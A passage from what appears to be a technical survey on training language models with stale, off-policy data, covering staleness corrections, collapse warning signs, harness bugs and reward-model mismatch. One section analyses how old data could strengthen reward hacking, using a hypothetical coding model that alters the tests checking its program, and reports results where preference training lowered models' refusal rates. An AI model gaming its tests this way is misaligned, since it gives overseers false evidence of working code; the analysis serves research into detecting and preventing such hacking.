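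An $M_2$ of 0.04 corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.22 or 0.82, close to the ends of PPO's usual range. But M2PO limits the average over a batch, so a single token can go far beyond that range. A token with a ratio of 3 contributes 1.21 to the sum. M2PO would drop this token in the earlier four-token example with a positive advantage. In a batch with 99 other tokens whose ratios are all 1, $M_2$ would be 0.012 and M2PO would keep it. Like PPO's clip, M2PO does not limit large ratios when the advantage is negative.

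The table gives average accuracy (in per cent) on eight maths benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

M2PO on old data matched or beat GRPO on fresh data for five of the six models and came within half a point for the other. M2PO might have scored higher still on fresh data, so this comparison doesn't show that staleness was harmless. Zheng and colleagues also chose each model's best checkpoint by its scores on the same benchmarks, which can hide a decline late in training.

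Other researchers have had less success with M2PO. It became unstable in the runs by Huang and colleagues. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* permitted a lag of only about eight updates, and M2PO still scored below synchronous training, averaging 38.8% against 41.1% on six maths benchmarks and 39.1% against 45.1% on maths with a code tool. Asynchronous training without M2PO scored lower, at 36.3% and 29.2%. These comparisons come from developers of a competing method.

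### Generation lag and waiting lag

Zheng and colleagues set the lag by hand. In an ordinary asynchronous system, it comes from both generation and waiting. If the trainer has made $c$ updates when the rollout is finished and $j$ when it uses the rollout, and version $v_t$ wrote token $t$, the average lag is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(j-v_t)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{generation}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{waiting}}$$

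Suppose version 10 of the model wrote half of an answer and version 12 wrote the rest. If the trainer was at version 12 when the answer was finished and at version 17 when it trained on the answer, the generation lag is 1 and the waiting lag is 5.

A backlog of finished rollouts adds waiting lag without making training faster. If 60 groups of rollouts are waiting and the trainer uses 12 per update, a new group waits about five updates. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* proposes PACE (Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness), a method that discards rollouts when the backlog exceeds a target. With a target of 48 groups, PACE would aim to discard 12 of the 60, or 20%.

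When the sampler loads new weights, PACE recomputes the probabilities of the text already written and measures how much they have changed. If the change is small, PACE gives generation lag little weight, but it always counts waiting lag in full. It makes this adjustment because long answers to hard problems accumulate more generation lag, so simply discarding the rollouts with the greatest lag would leave data that favours easy problems.

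This measure of change worked better than age alone. With Qwen3-8B, discarding rollouts by age raised the average maths score from 36.3% to 39.2%, and PACE raised it to 41.3%, about the same as synchronous training. With a four-billion-parameter model that used a code tool, the score was 29.2% without discarding, 45.8% when discarding by age and 47.9% with PACE. Discarding by age produced most of the gain in both cases. A PACE step took 28 seconds, compared with 26 for unfiltered asynchronous training and 97 for synchronous training. All scores come from the best evaluation in the first 300 steps.

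### Warning signs inside the model

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, measured the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients as a possible sign of trouble. It is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Ten mutually perpendicular steps of equal length move the model only about 3.2 step lengths from where it started, while ten steps in the same direction move it ten. Errors that repeat from one update to the next can therefore build up quickly.

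In a test of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the similarity between consecutive gradients stayed near zero during synchronous training. With a lag of 8 updates, it spiked around step 180, and the reward collapsed around step 220. With a lag of 16, it rose from about step 80, and the reward collapsed around step 150. The proposed remedy, Gradient Alignment Control, leaves the gradient unchanged while the similarity is low. Above a first threshold, it shrinks the part of the gradient that points along the previous one. If that threshold is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.4, that part shrinks to a quarter of its size. Above a second threshold, the trainer skips the update.

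The warning can come much later than in these runs. Song and colleagues measured the same similarity in their Llama sweep. In all three seeds of the collapsing run closest to the stability threshold, it fell to about 0.05, as in stable runs, and rose again only shortly before the reward dropped. One reason may be that AdamW rescales each parameter's gradient, so parameters with small gradients can move steadily together while contributing almost nothing to the similarity of the raw gradients. Stable runs also had high similarity for a while early in training.

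The two sets of experiments also differ on whether lag affects when training collapses. In the runs by Xu and colleagues, collapse came sooner with more lag, at about step 220 for a lag of 8, 150 for 16 and 130 for 32. In the Llama sweep, lag did not affect the timing. Song and colleagues' theory allows for both results, because lag should stop mattering only once the model is drifting at its maximum speed, but neither paper tests whether this explains the difference.

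Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Reusing*, found a different sign when they made several updates on each batch. They studied six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on maths, web shopping, a simulated household and questions that required searching. Reuse sped up learning at first, then severely reduced performance. At that point, the weights of the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token, suddenly began to change much faster, while the earlier layers kept changing at a steady rate. This surge did not occur when they used each batch for only one update, even over a full training run.

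The error from a badly weighted token enters the network at the output layer. It has to pass backwards through other layers to reach the rest of the model, and for tokens that the model considers unlikely, this passage usually weakens it. Miao and colleagues also prove that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(\rho_i^2-1)\;\ge\;\frac{\|G\|^2}{c_{\max}}-1$$

where $G$ is the output layer's gradient, $T$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $c_{\max}$ depends on the largest contribution a token could make at a ratio of 1. The left side is an estimate of the chi-squared divergence between the policies. A large enough gradient therefore proves that they have moved apart. A small gradient proves nothing, because the contributions of different tokens can cancel.

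Their method monitors the size of this gradient. When it jumps far above its recent values, the trainer discards the gradient before it reaches the optimiser and moves on to a new batch. This matched or exceeded the performance of single-use training with up to 2.93 times the sample efficiency. The surge in the weights is a less useful warning sign because it coincided with the loss of performance. Miao and colleagues compared the weights only every ten steps, so their measurements cannot show which came first.

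### How much depends on the set-up

All these comparisons rely on code that delays the sampler, selects the data and computes the loss. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, found that mistakes in this code can reverse the ranking of two methods. Pan was testing SAN, a new method that does not need the sampler's probabilities, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model. At first SAN outperformed PPO clipping and truncated importance sampling, but much of its lead came from faults in the set-up.

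In the PPO runs, the sampler copied the weights only every 96 updates. Accuracy on grade-school maths peaked at 73–74% and then fell below 30% with all three random seeds. The clip never took effect, even though the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer reached 7 to 9 nats per token. The trainer compared the current policy with probabilities it had recomputed at the start of the same update, and with one update per batch, the ratio between the two is always exactly 1. Truncated importance sampling, which used the probabilities the sampler had recorded, finished at 76–79%, about level with the SAN variant in the same test.

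A separate program for a single graphics processor had another fault. Its queue was meant to supply data up to 32 updates old, but it supplied the first batch for 33 updates in a row. With truncated importance sampling, the reward fell to zero after update 50. When Pan gave every update a new batch with the same schedule of ages, the model reached 67–68% on held-out problems. The recorded data ages were correct in both cases, so only a record of which batch the trainer used would have exposed the fault. SAN still led by 7 to 10 points in this program.

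Pan also found that a launch script did not pass the random seed to the importance-sampling runs, so three runs with different labels used the same data order. The code for two SAN variants did not match their written formulas. Pan recommends comparing methods seed by seed and testing each loss function against its equation on a fixed input.

The clip may also have been inactive in the Llama sweep. Song and colleagues used the same training library, verl, with one update per batch, and they do not report how many tokens the clip removed. If their trainer also recomputed the old probabilities, the sweep measured GRPO without clipping. That would help explain why their runs collapsed at lags below eight, while clipped GRPO did not collapse at a lag of 256 in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues.

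*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* makes this more plausible. Its Qwen3-8B runs used the same maths dataset and model as Song and colleagues, but computed the ratios from recorded probabilities. With a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a permitted lag of eight, the product of the two was about $8\times10^{-6}$, well above the Llama threshold. Song and colleagues' timing rule for Qwen3-8B would predict a collapse at update 64, but over 400 steps the paper reports slower early learning instead. The clip may explain the difference, but so may the number of rollouts per update, which was 144 instead of 2,048.

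### A better predictor than lag

Within one set-up, the product of lag and learning rate predicts failure better than lag alone. In the Llama sweep, an interval of 16 updates was safe at one learning rate but led to collapse at twice that rate. The threshold for collapse differs between set-ups. In Pan's runs with an interval of 64 and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, the product was 40 times the lowest value at which the Llama models collapsed. Uncorrected GRPO still finished at 74–78% after 100 updates, although one run extended to 300 updates fell from a peak of 82% to 72%.

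The measured difference between the sampler's and the trainer's token probabilities is probably a better guide across set-ups, because it reflects the effects of the learning rate, the optimiser and the batch size. M2PO used the same limit on squared log-ratios for all six models, and PACE did better when it used changes in probability as well as age. Both results support measuring the distance between the policies directly, but neither study tested whether that distance predicts collapse better than the product of lag and learning rate does.

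The measurement must use the probabilities that the sampler recorded, because recomputed ones can hide the difference completely. An average can miss a few very large ratios, so a trainer should also track a squared measure or the largest ratios. A developer can use the product to choose settings before a run and the measured difference to decide when to intervene during it, much as VCPO lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls.

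## How off-policy updates could strengthen reward hacking

Reward hacking can go unnoticed for much longer than a training collapse because it raises the training reward, whereas a collapse lowers it. There are five arguments that old data make reward hacking worse. Each combines a mathematical property of the update with a conjecture about how models behave in practice.

Reward hacking can occur without old data. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to rewards that compress complicated human aims into a simple score, and to optimisation strong enough to find outputs where the score is wrong. The claim about off-policy training is therefore that, with the same faulty reward, old data would make hacking more common, earlier or harder to remove.

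### Weighting an exploit

Suppose a coding model sometimes alters the tests that check its program. The behaviour policy $\mu$ did this in 1% of its rollouts, and the current policy $\pi$ does it in 10%. If the whole rollout counts as one action, an exploit has an importance weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10, and the other rollouts have an average weight of 0.90/0.99 = 0.91.

A weight of 10 raises the exploits' weighted share of the batch from 1% to 10%, which matches their share in fresh data. On average, exact weighting therefore reinforces the exploit by the same amount as on-policy training with the same reward.

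Individual batches are far from this average. Of all batches of 64 old rollouts, 53% contain no exploit, because $0.99^{64}\approx0.53$. Another 34% contain exactly one, which carries about 15% of the batch's total weight. A fresh batch would contain about six exploits on average, and only one in 850 would contain none. Old data therefore reinforce the exploit through fewer, larger updates. This would amplify hacking only if a few large updates had a greater lasting effect than many small ones with the same total. That is a conjecture, and the many batches without exploits could just as well slow the growth of hacking.

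Capping the weights also changes the average. With a cap of 2, the exploits' share of the total weight falls to about 2%, and each exploit receives a fifth of its correct weight. This slows hacking when the reward favours the exploit, but it also weakens any penalty the developer has added for altering tests by the same factor.

PPO's clipping treats rewards and penalties differently. The table shows an exploit's weight when the exploit has become more common or rarer since the old policy generated the data. "Rewarded" means a positive advantage and "penalised" a negative one.

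| Correction | Grew from 1% to 10%, rewarded | Grew from 1% to 10%, penalised | Fell from 10% to 1%, rewarded | Fell from 10% to 1%, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact weight | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncation at 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PPO clipping | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| TOPR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Clipping helps the developer when an exploit has become more common, because old data can no longer reinforce it but can still penalise it at full strength. It helps less when an exploit is disappearing, because old data stop pushing the exploit down once its probability ratio falls below 0.8.

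Changing the clipping rule can make it favor rewards for an exploit over penalties. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025), which trains models to operate mobile apps, also blocks negative updates when the ratio is above the clipping range, and leaves positive updates unclipped. If an exploit had become likely enough since it was sampled to push its ratio above the range, this rule would keep the updates that reward it and drop those that penalize it.

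PPO clips tokens rather than whole rollouts, so its effect also depends on how the ratio of 10 is spread across tokens. If it comes from one token, such as the one that opens the test file, clipping stops the old data from making that choice more likely. The later tokens still have ratios near 1, so the model keeps getting better at completing an exploit it has begun. If the ratio is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, each token's ratio is only about 1.002 and none of them are clipped.

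### Replay that favours high rewards

A trainer that stores old rollouts can choose which ones to keep. If 1% of the rollouts are exploits, all of which outscore every honest attempt, and the trainer keeps the tenth with the highest proxy reward, then exploits make up 10% of the rollouts it keeps.

The usual importance weights do not correct for this choice, because they compare the current policy with the policy that generated the rollout and do not include the rule that selected it. In the example, the exploits would keep their weight of 10 even though the buffer now supplies them ten times as often, so they would account for about 55% of the total weight.

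The tenfold increase requires exploits to rank above honest answers. With a pass-or-fail test, a successful exploit only ties with an honest success. If a fraction $e$ of rollouts are exploits that pass, and honest attempts pass with probability $h$, the share of exploits among the stored successes is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)h}$$

If 1% of attempts are exploits ($e=0.01$), exploits make up only 2% of stored successes when honest attempts pass half the time, 50% when they pass 1% of the time, and 100% when the model cannot solve the problem honestly. Stored successes are therefore most likely to be exploits on the hardest problems.

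Several replay methods store successes in this way. *RLEP* keeps a separate pool for each question, containing only answers that the verifier accepted, and adds some of them to every group of fresh attempts. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, ARPO, a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, adds a stored success only when all the fresh attempts have failed. If the reward allows exploits, stored successes are most likely to be exploits on tasks where all the fresh attempts fail. In a group of eight where the only success is an exploit, the update reinforces only that exploit, and GRPO's usual scaling gives it an advantage of 2.65, the largest possible for that group size with pass-or-fail rewards.

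Yoo and colleagues prioritise stored rollouts by the size of their advantage, which favours rare outcomes. Their buffer replays a lone success in a group of eight about 1.6 times as often as a success from an evenly divided group. They don't correct for this over-sampling, because replaying such rollouts more often is the purpose of the buffer. The rule can favour a rare exploit that was rewarded, but it equally favours rare failures, including exploits that were penalised. Their method raised average accuracy on maths benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, but maths problems with known answers are a poor test of how replay affects exploits.

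Replay priorities can also become outdated. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary prioritised replay consistently made language models worse. When a rollout's priority is the size of its reward, it stays fixed after collection, so old high-reward rollouts continue to dominate the samples. An exploit stored early in training would likewise keep its high priority, even if the model had since found better solutions.

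Their method, FreshPER, multiplies each priority by $e^{-\text{age}/\tau}$. With $\tau=100$, the priority halves about every 69 updates. FreshPER also gives less weight to rollouts that the buffer draws more often. At full strength, a rollout drawn ten times as often counts a tenth as much each time it is drawn, which cancels the effect of the priorities on the average update. However, this weighting starts weak and reaches full strength only as training proceeds. It also cannot restore rollouts that a buffer has thrown away, so it would not fix the problem in the example where the trainer keeps only the top tenth.

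The increase in the exploits' share follows from the selection rule and the scores. Filtering fresh rollouts by reward would raise that share just as much. But a buffer of old data can keep supplying an exploit after the current policy has stopped producing it. We can only guess how often real replay buffers spread exploits this way.

### Old scores after a repair

Developers sometimes discover an exploit during training and change the reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduced Dynalize, a system that automates this. Periodically, a language model reads recent rollouts and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every rollout. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward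 model's score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With Dynalize, the models could train for longer and reached better results.

Fixing the reward function does not change the scores it has already assigned. Suppose the system scores each rollout when it finishes, and the rollout then waits in the pool for five updates. The trainer will keep rewarding the exploit for five updates after the fix. If the later penalty is as strong as the earlier reward, the exploit will take about five more updates to fall back to how common it was at the time of the fix.

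Only waiting causes this delay, because generation lag occurs before scoring. A system that scores rollouts just before using them avoids it.

Importance weights do not help, because they correct for how often an answer appears, not for errors in its reward. In the first example, exact weighting multiplies the outdated reward by 10, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the unrepaired reward.

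Replay can prolong the problem indefinitely. Suppose the trainer adds two stored exploits, each with an old reward of 1, to eight fresh attempts at a problem that the model cannot solve honestly. After the repair, all the fresh attempts earn 0, including any new exploits. The mean reward is 0.2, so each stored exploit has an advantage of 0.8 and each fresh attempt has −0.2. If the current policy uses the exploit with probability $x$, about $8x$ of the fresh attempts are exploits. Without importance weights, the net push on the exploit's logit is

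$$2\times0.8-8x\times0.2=1.6\,(1-x)$$

The push is positive for every $x$ below 1, so the exploit keeps becoming more likely even though its repaired reward is zero. PPO's clip could stop this once the decisive token became 1.2 times as likely as it was under the old policy. TOPR would not stop it, because it gives an exploit with an outdated positive score the same full weight as a good answer.

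The trainer can prevent this by dropping old rollouts or rescoring them. Yoo and colleagues limit rollouts to a maximum age of ten training steps, which would also limit how long old scores stay in use. Rescoring is harder with group-relative advantages, because changing one reward changes the advantage of every answer in the group.

Suppose an exploit was the only success among four answers, so its advantage was 0.75 and each of the others had −0.25. Under the repaired reward, all four have a reward of 0 and an advantage of 0. If the trainer removes only the exploit, the other three keep their outdated advantage of −0.25, and the update makes them less likely because they scored lower than the exploit. Recomputing the advantages requires the whole group, but a buffer that stores individual rollouts may no longer hold the rest of it. For tasks with tools, rescoring may also require the files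 or web pages as they were when the rollout ended.

The delay follows from the order of events, regardless of how models generalise. It requires only that the reward changes during training and that old scores remain in use. How much it matters in real runs remains open, because Baldo and colleagues compared training with and without penalties and did not compare rescored rollouts with rollouts that kept their old scores.

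### Copying the log

Training can also exploit the statistical estimate of a policy's value instead of the reward. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) describes this problem in learning from stored records, such as which advertisement a website showed and whether the visitor clicked.

In a simple version of their example, there are $k$ prompts and $k$ possible answers to each. The old policy chose answers uniformly at random, and the log contains one answer per prompt. Every possible answer earns a reward of 1, so every policy has a true value of 1. A new policy that always repeats the logged answers gives each of them a probability of 1, compared with $1/k$ under the old policy. Each importance weight is therefore $k$, and so is the policy's estimated value. With 1,000 possible answers per prompt, the estimate is 1,000 times the true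 value.

The importance-weighted estimate is unbiased for a fixed policy. The error appears when an optimiser searches for the policy with the highest estimate on one particular log. In the original example, the right answer to each prompt earns 2 and every other answer earns 1. The best policy has an estimated value of about 2, but a policy that copies the log has an estimated value of at least $k$, so the optimiser selects the copy.

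Swaminathan and Joachims call this "propensity overfitting". The estimate rises because the policy increases the average importance weight, not because it chooses better answers. If we subtract 2 from every reward, all rewards become 0 or negative, and a policy can reach the highest possible estimate, 0, by never choosing an answer in the log.

The same behaviour appeared on real data. On one dataset, the learner chose which of 22 labels applied to each item, using only feedback on an earlier model's choices. The average importance weight, which should be 1, was 2.80 when all rewards were positive and 0.000 when all were negative. With negative rewards, the learner did worse than random guessing, with about 17 wrong labels per item instead of 2.

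Their remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat V=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

This self-normalised estimate is a weighted average of the observed rewards, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. In the simple example it is always 1. With self-normalisation, the average weight on the dataset with 22 labels was about 0.94 and the error was about 2.1 labels, whether the rewards were positive or negative. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) favours an additive correction. One version subtracts a baseline from the rewards before weighting them and adds it back afterwards. With a baseline of 1, this also gives the right value in the simple example.

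Self-normalisation can fail when the log does not cover every action the new policy might take. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that the optimiser can then raise the estimate by moving probability away from the logged actions, which shrinks the denominator. If a policy puts 99% of its probability on answers outside the log and 1% on logged answers that received a reward of 1, the self-normalised estimate is 1, whatever reward the other answers would receive.

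For language models, the main conditions for propensity overfitting are a flexible policy, large weights and enough training on the same data to memorise it. Setlur and colleagues suspected memorisation when they repeatedly trained on stored solutions, so offline training and heavy replay could meet these conditions. By contrast, ordinary asynchronous training uses each rollout a few times at most. PPO's clip removes the gain from making a rewarded token more than 1.2 times as likely, and GRPO's baseline produces no update when all the rewards in a group are equal.

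Propensity overfitting is not in itself reward hacking. A policy that copies logged answers has a high estimated value, but its proxy reward on fresh rollouts is no higher than before. Like objective-level hacking, it exploits an error in the training objective rather than in the scoring of behaviour. It would contribute to reward hacking if the copied answers were exploits, or if avoiding logged answers led the policy to exploits outside the log. The overfitting follows from a derivation and has experimental support in classification, but its link to reward hacking in language models is a conjecture.

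### Where suppressed probability goes

The fifth and last argument is that old data produces too many negative updates, which shift probability away from bad answers and toward outputs that the proxy reward was never tested on.

In a policy with a separate logit for each answer, a negative update with step size $\eta$ on a bad answer $b$ lowers its logit by $\eta(1-\pi_b)$ and raises the logit of every other answer $j$ by $\eta\pi_j$. Answers that are already likely therefore get the largest increase. For example, if a common answer has a probability of 80%, a rarer good answer 19% and the bad answer 1%, a single large update with $\eta=1$ changes these to 88.4%, 11.4% and 0.2%. The common answer gains 8.4 percentage points, of which 7.6 come from the good answer and only 0.8 from the bad one.

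This is called the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, finds that it arises with "easy negatives", bad answers to which the model already assigns low probability. If the bad answer in the example had started at 30%, with the other two in the same proportion as before, the same update would have cut the good answer's probability by 12% instead of 40%.

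Old data can contain many easy negatives, which are rare in fresh data because the current policy seldom generates them. Uncorrected training keeps penalising them as often as the old policy generated them.

The increase in penalties and the squeezing effect are both derived. But in this example, probability moves to the answer the model already writes most often, which the proxy has scored many times. The argument is incomplete without another mechanism that moves probability to untested outputs.

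Experiments with DPO suggest one way off-policy updates could strengthen reward hacking. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected answer, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on a single prompt to prefer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose the most.

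This happens because the model has a vector for each possible token, and the update moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors. When the tokens are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction can favour a word with a different or opposite meaning.

The effect also appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that each model had written itself. The Llama model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the Gemma model's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so nothing in those pairs discouraged the harmful answers that replaced refusals.

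This is the best evidence that training can move probability to answers outside the training pairs, but old data did not cause that shift. The models had written the pairs themselves just before training, and one set of answers written by other models produced no displacement. The similarity of the two answers in a pair mattered most. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers had the least similar representations in the model, the drop in refusals disappeared. Staleness could still contribute, because DPO keeps using the same pairs while the model changes.

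Displacement occurs in GRPO as well as DPO. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that GRPO can leave correct answers no more likely than before, or less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* tracks this in models that answer questions with a search tool. Early in training, correct answers stopped becoming more likely, and then they slowly lost probability while the reward was still rising. After about step 120, their probability dropped sharply, the gradient exploded and training collapsed.

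The wrong answers in that study had low probability under the model and resembled the correct ones, and both conditions made displacement worse. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong answers began with a search that found the right documents, so penalising them also penalised good searches. With old data, the wrong answers would tend to be even less likely under the model. But in the study, the model ended up writing random, meaningless tokens and the reward fell, so the displaced probability did not lead to successful exploits.

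Negative updates may also fail to remove a whole class of bad behaviour. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that GRPO concentrates its penalties on the few wrong answers it has sampled and does not move the policy away from wrong answers in general. By analogy, penalising one way of altering a test might lead the model to use another. However, the side effects of negative updates may not always be harmful. In the DPO experiments in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), negative examples mainly shaped the model's behaviour outside the training distribution and late in training, which the paper suggests may help the model generalise.

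Displacement would strengthen reward hacking only if the displaced probability reached outputs that are bad but score well. Untested outputs usually fail a strict checker, but a learned reward model is more likely to overrate unfamiliar text. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nothing in the mathematics directs probability towards bad outputs that score well.

### Why stale data might delay hacking

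A model has to learn an exploit before it can use it often. Stale data can slow early learning, as it did in the maths runs of *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, though those runs did not measure hacking.

The first example shows why the same could happen to an exploit. Suppose the exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0 and the baseline is the mean reward. If exploits make up a share $q$ of the data, uncorrected training raises the exploit's logit at a rate of $q(1-q)$, whatever the current policy is. Fresh data with 10% exploits give a rate of 0.09, while old data with 1% give 0.0099, about nine times slower. As an exploit spreads during on-policy training, it becomes more common in the next batch, and stale data delay this feedback.

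The same delay works against the developer when an exploit is disappearing. If the old policy used the exploit 10% of the time and the current one uses it 1% of the time, the old positive scores reinforce it nine times as strongly as scores from fresh data would. Uncorrected stale data therefore slow both the growth of an exploit and its removal.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an analogous restriction on updates in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They found that the main direction of the weight changes shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. When they confined the gradients to directions found in clean training, the models took longer to exploit shortcuts and performed better on the maths tasks. This supports the idea that restricting updates can delay hacking, but training on stale data does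 not confine updates to clean directions. If the bias from stale data pushes the model away from those directions, we would expect more hacking.

Off-policy training can also speed up learning. The model can learn more from the same number of rollouts when it is updated several times on each batch, and an asynchronous system makes more updates per day. A developer with a fixed deadline may therefore optimise the proxy reward further than on-policy training would have allowed.

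Whether staleness appears to affect reward hacking can depend on how the runs are compared. Suppose an exploit usually appears once the proxy reward reaches 0.8, which takes the on-policy run 200 updates and the stale run 300. At update 250, only the on-policy run shows hacking, but the runs don't differ when compared at equal proxy reward. Testing whether staleness changes the tendency to hack, and not just the speed of learning, requires comparing the true reward at equal proxy reward as well as after equal numbers of updates.

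## Reward models fitted to an older policy's outputs

Old data can also enter training through a learned reward model. Developers fit the reward model to comparisons between outputs of an early policy, then use it to score the outputs of every later one, which differ from the data it was trained on. Using fresh rollouts for every policy update does not fix this mismatch, because a fresh rollout usually differs slightly more from the reward model's training data than a stale one does.

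In the usual procedure, the model writes two answers to a prompt before reinforcement learning begins, and a person picks the better one. The reward model $r$ learns to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

By this formula, an answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one.

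### Why more comparisons do not help

Suppose that answers have 20, 40 or 60 words and true rewards of 0, 1 and 0. The reward model can only add a fixed amount $\theta$ for every 20 words, so it cannot represent these rewards. The original policy writes the three lengths 50%, 45% and 5% of the time. Most comparisons between answers of different lengths are therefore between 20 and 40 words, where the longer answer usually wins, so the best fit is $\theta=0.56$.

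Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer, until the shares are 5%, 45% and 50%. The best fit to comparisons between these answers would be $\theta=-0.56$. The reward model still has $\theta=0.56$, and fitting it to more comparisons from the original policy would give the same value.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as inconsistency. An estimate is consistent if it approaches the right value as data grows. The reward model's fitted parameters instead approach the best values for the original policy's outputs, which are generally not the best for the current policy's.

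The reward model's error carries over into the policy gradient, which multiplies $\nabla\log\pi$ by advantages computed from the model's rewards. In the example, fresh rollouts ensure that the gradient is correctly averaged over the current policy's answers, but the rewards still push the policy from 40 words towards 60, which lowers the true reward. Importance weights in the policy update cannot correct this. Even with unlimited comparisons and rollouts, training may not reach the best policy.

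The argument holds only if the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, the same parameters would be best for both policies, and training on unlimited comparisons would find them as long as the original policy could write every answer. With limited comparisons, the reward model would still be unreliable on answers the original policy rarely wrote.

### Weighting the comparisons

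Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model's loss with importance weights. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the compared answers and $\pi$ the current one. The corrected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[-w\,\log\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))\big],\qquad w=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

The probability that a person prefers $y^+$ is the same under both policies, so it cancels out of the weight. The method therefore needs no new answers or labels. In the example, a comparison between answers of 20 and 40 words gets a weight of 0.1, and one between answers of 40 and 60 words gets a weight of 10. These weights move the best fit from 0.56 to −0.56.

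These weights explode faster than those for single rollouts, because each one multiplies the importance weights of two whole answers. The policy has also moved much further from $\pi_0$ than an asynchronous trainer's policy moves from its sampler's. At a divergence of 20 nats per answer, a pair of answers has a divergence of 40 nats, and the Chatterjee and Diaconis threshold would be about $e^{40}$ comparisons, or more than $10^{17}$, while the experiments had 278,496.

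Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the corrected reward model's excess loss. The bound is proportional to the largest possible weight and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is 100 times as large, the same guarantee therefore requires about 10,000 times as many comparisons.

To limit the weights, they first replace the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current probability, so no weight can exceed 10. They then raise the result to the power of 0.001, which removes almost all of the correction. The largest possible weight becomes 1.002, and a pair that is $e^{40}$ times less likely under the current policy than under the old one still has a weight of 0.96.

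### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, because refitting it after every policy update would be impractical. At each refit, they also updated the KL penalty to measure the policy's distance from its latest version instead of the original. They used a larger reward model, with eight billion parameters, in place of human judges.

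The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that beat the reference answers. The uncorrected runs used PPO, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which used GRPO.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Uncorrected | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
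| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The method improved summaries substantially and chatbot answers by about three points. Only the result in the first row is an average over several random seeds. The win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the comparisons and judged the summaries. Refitting the reward model twice lengthened training by 19%, from 549 to 653 minutes.

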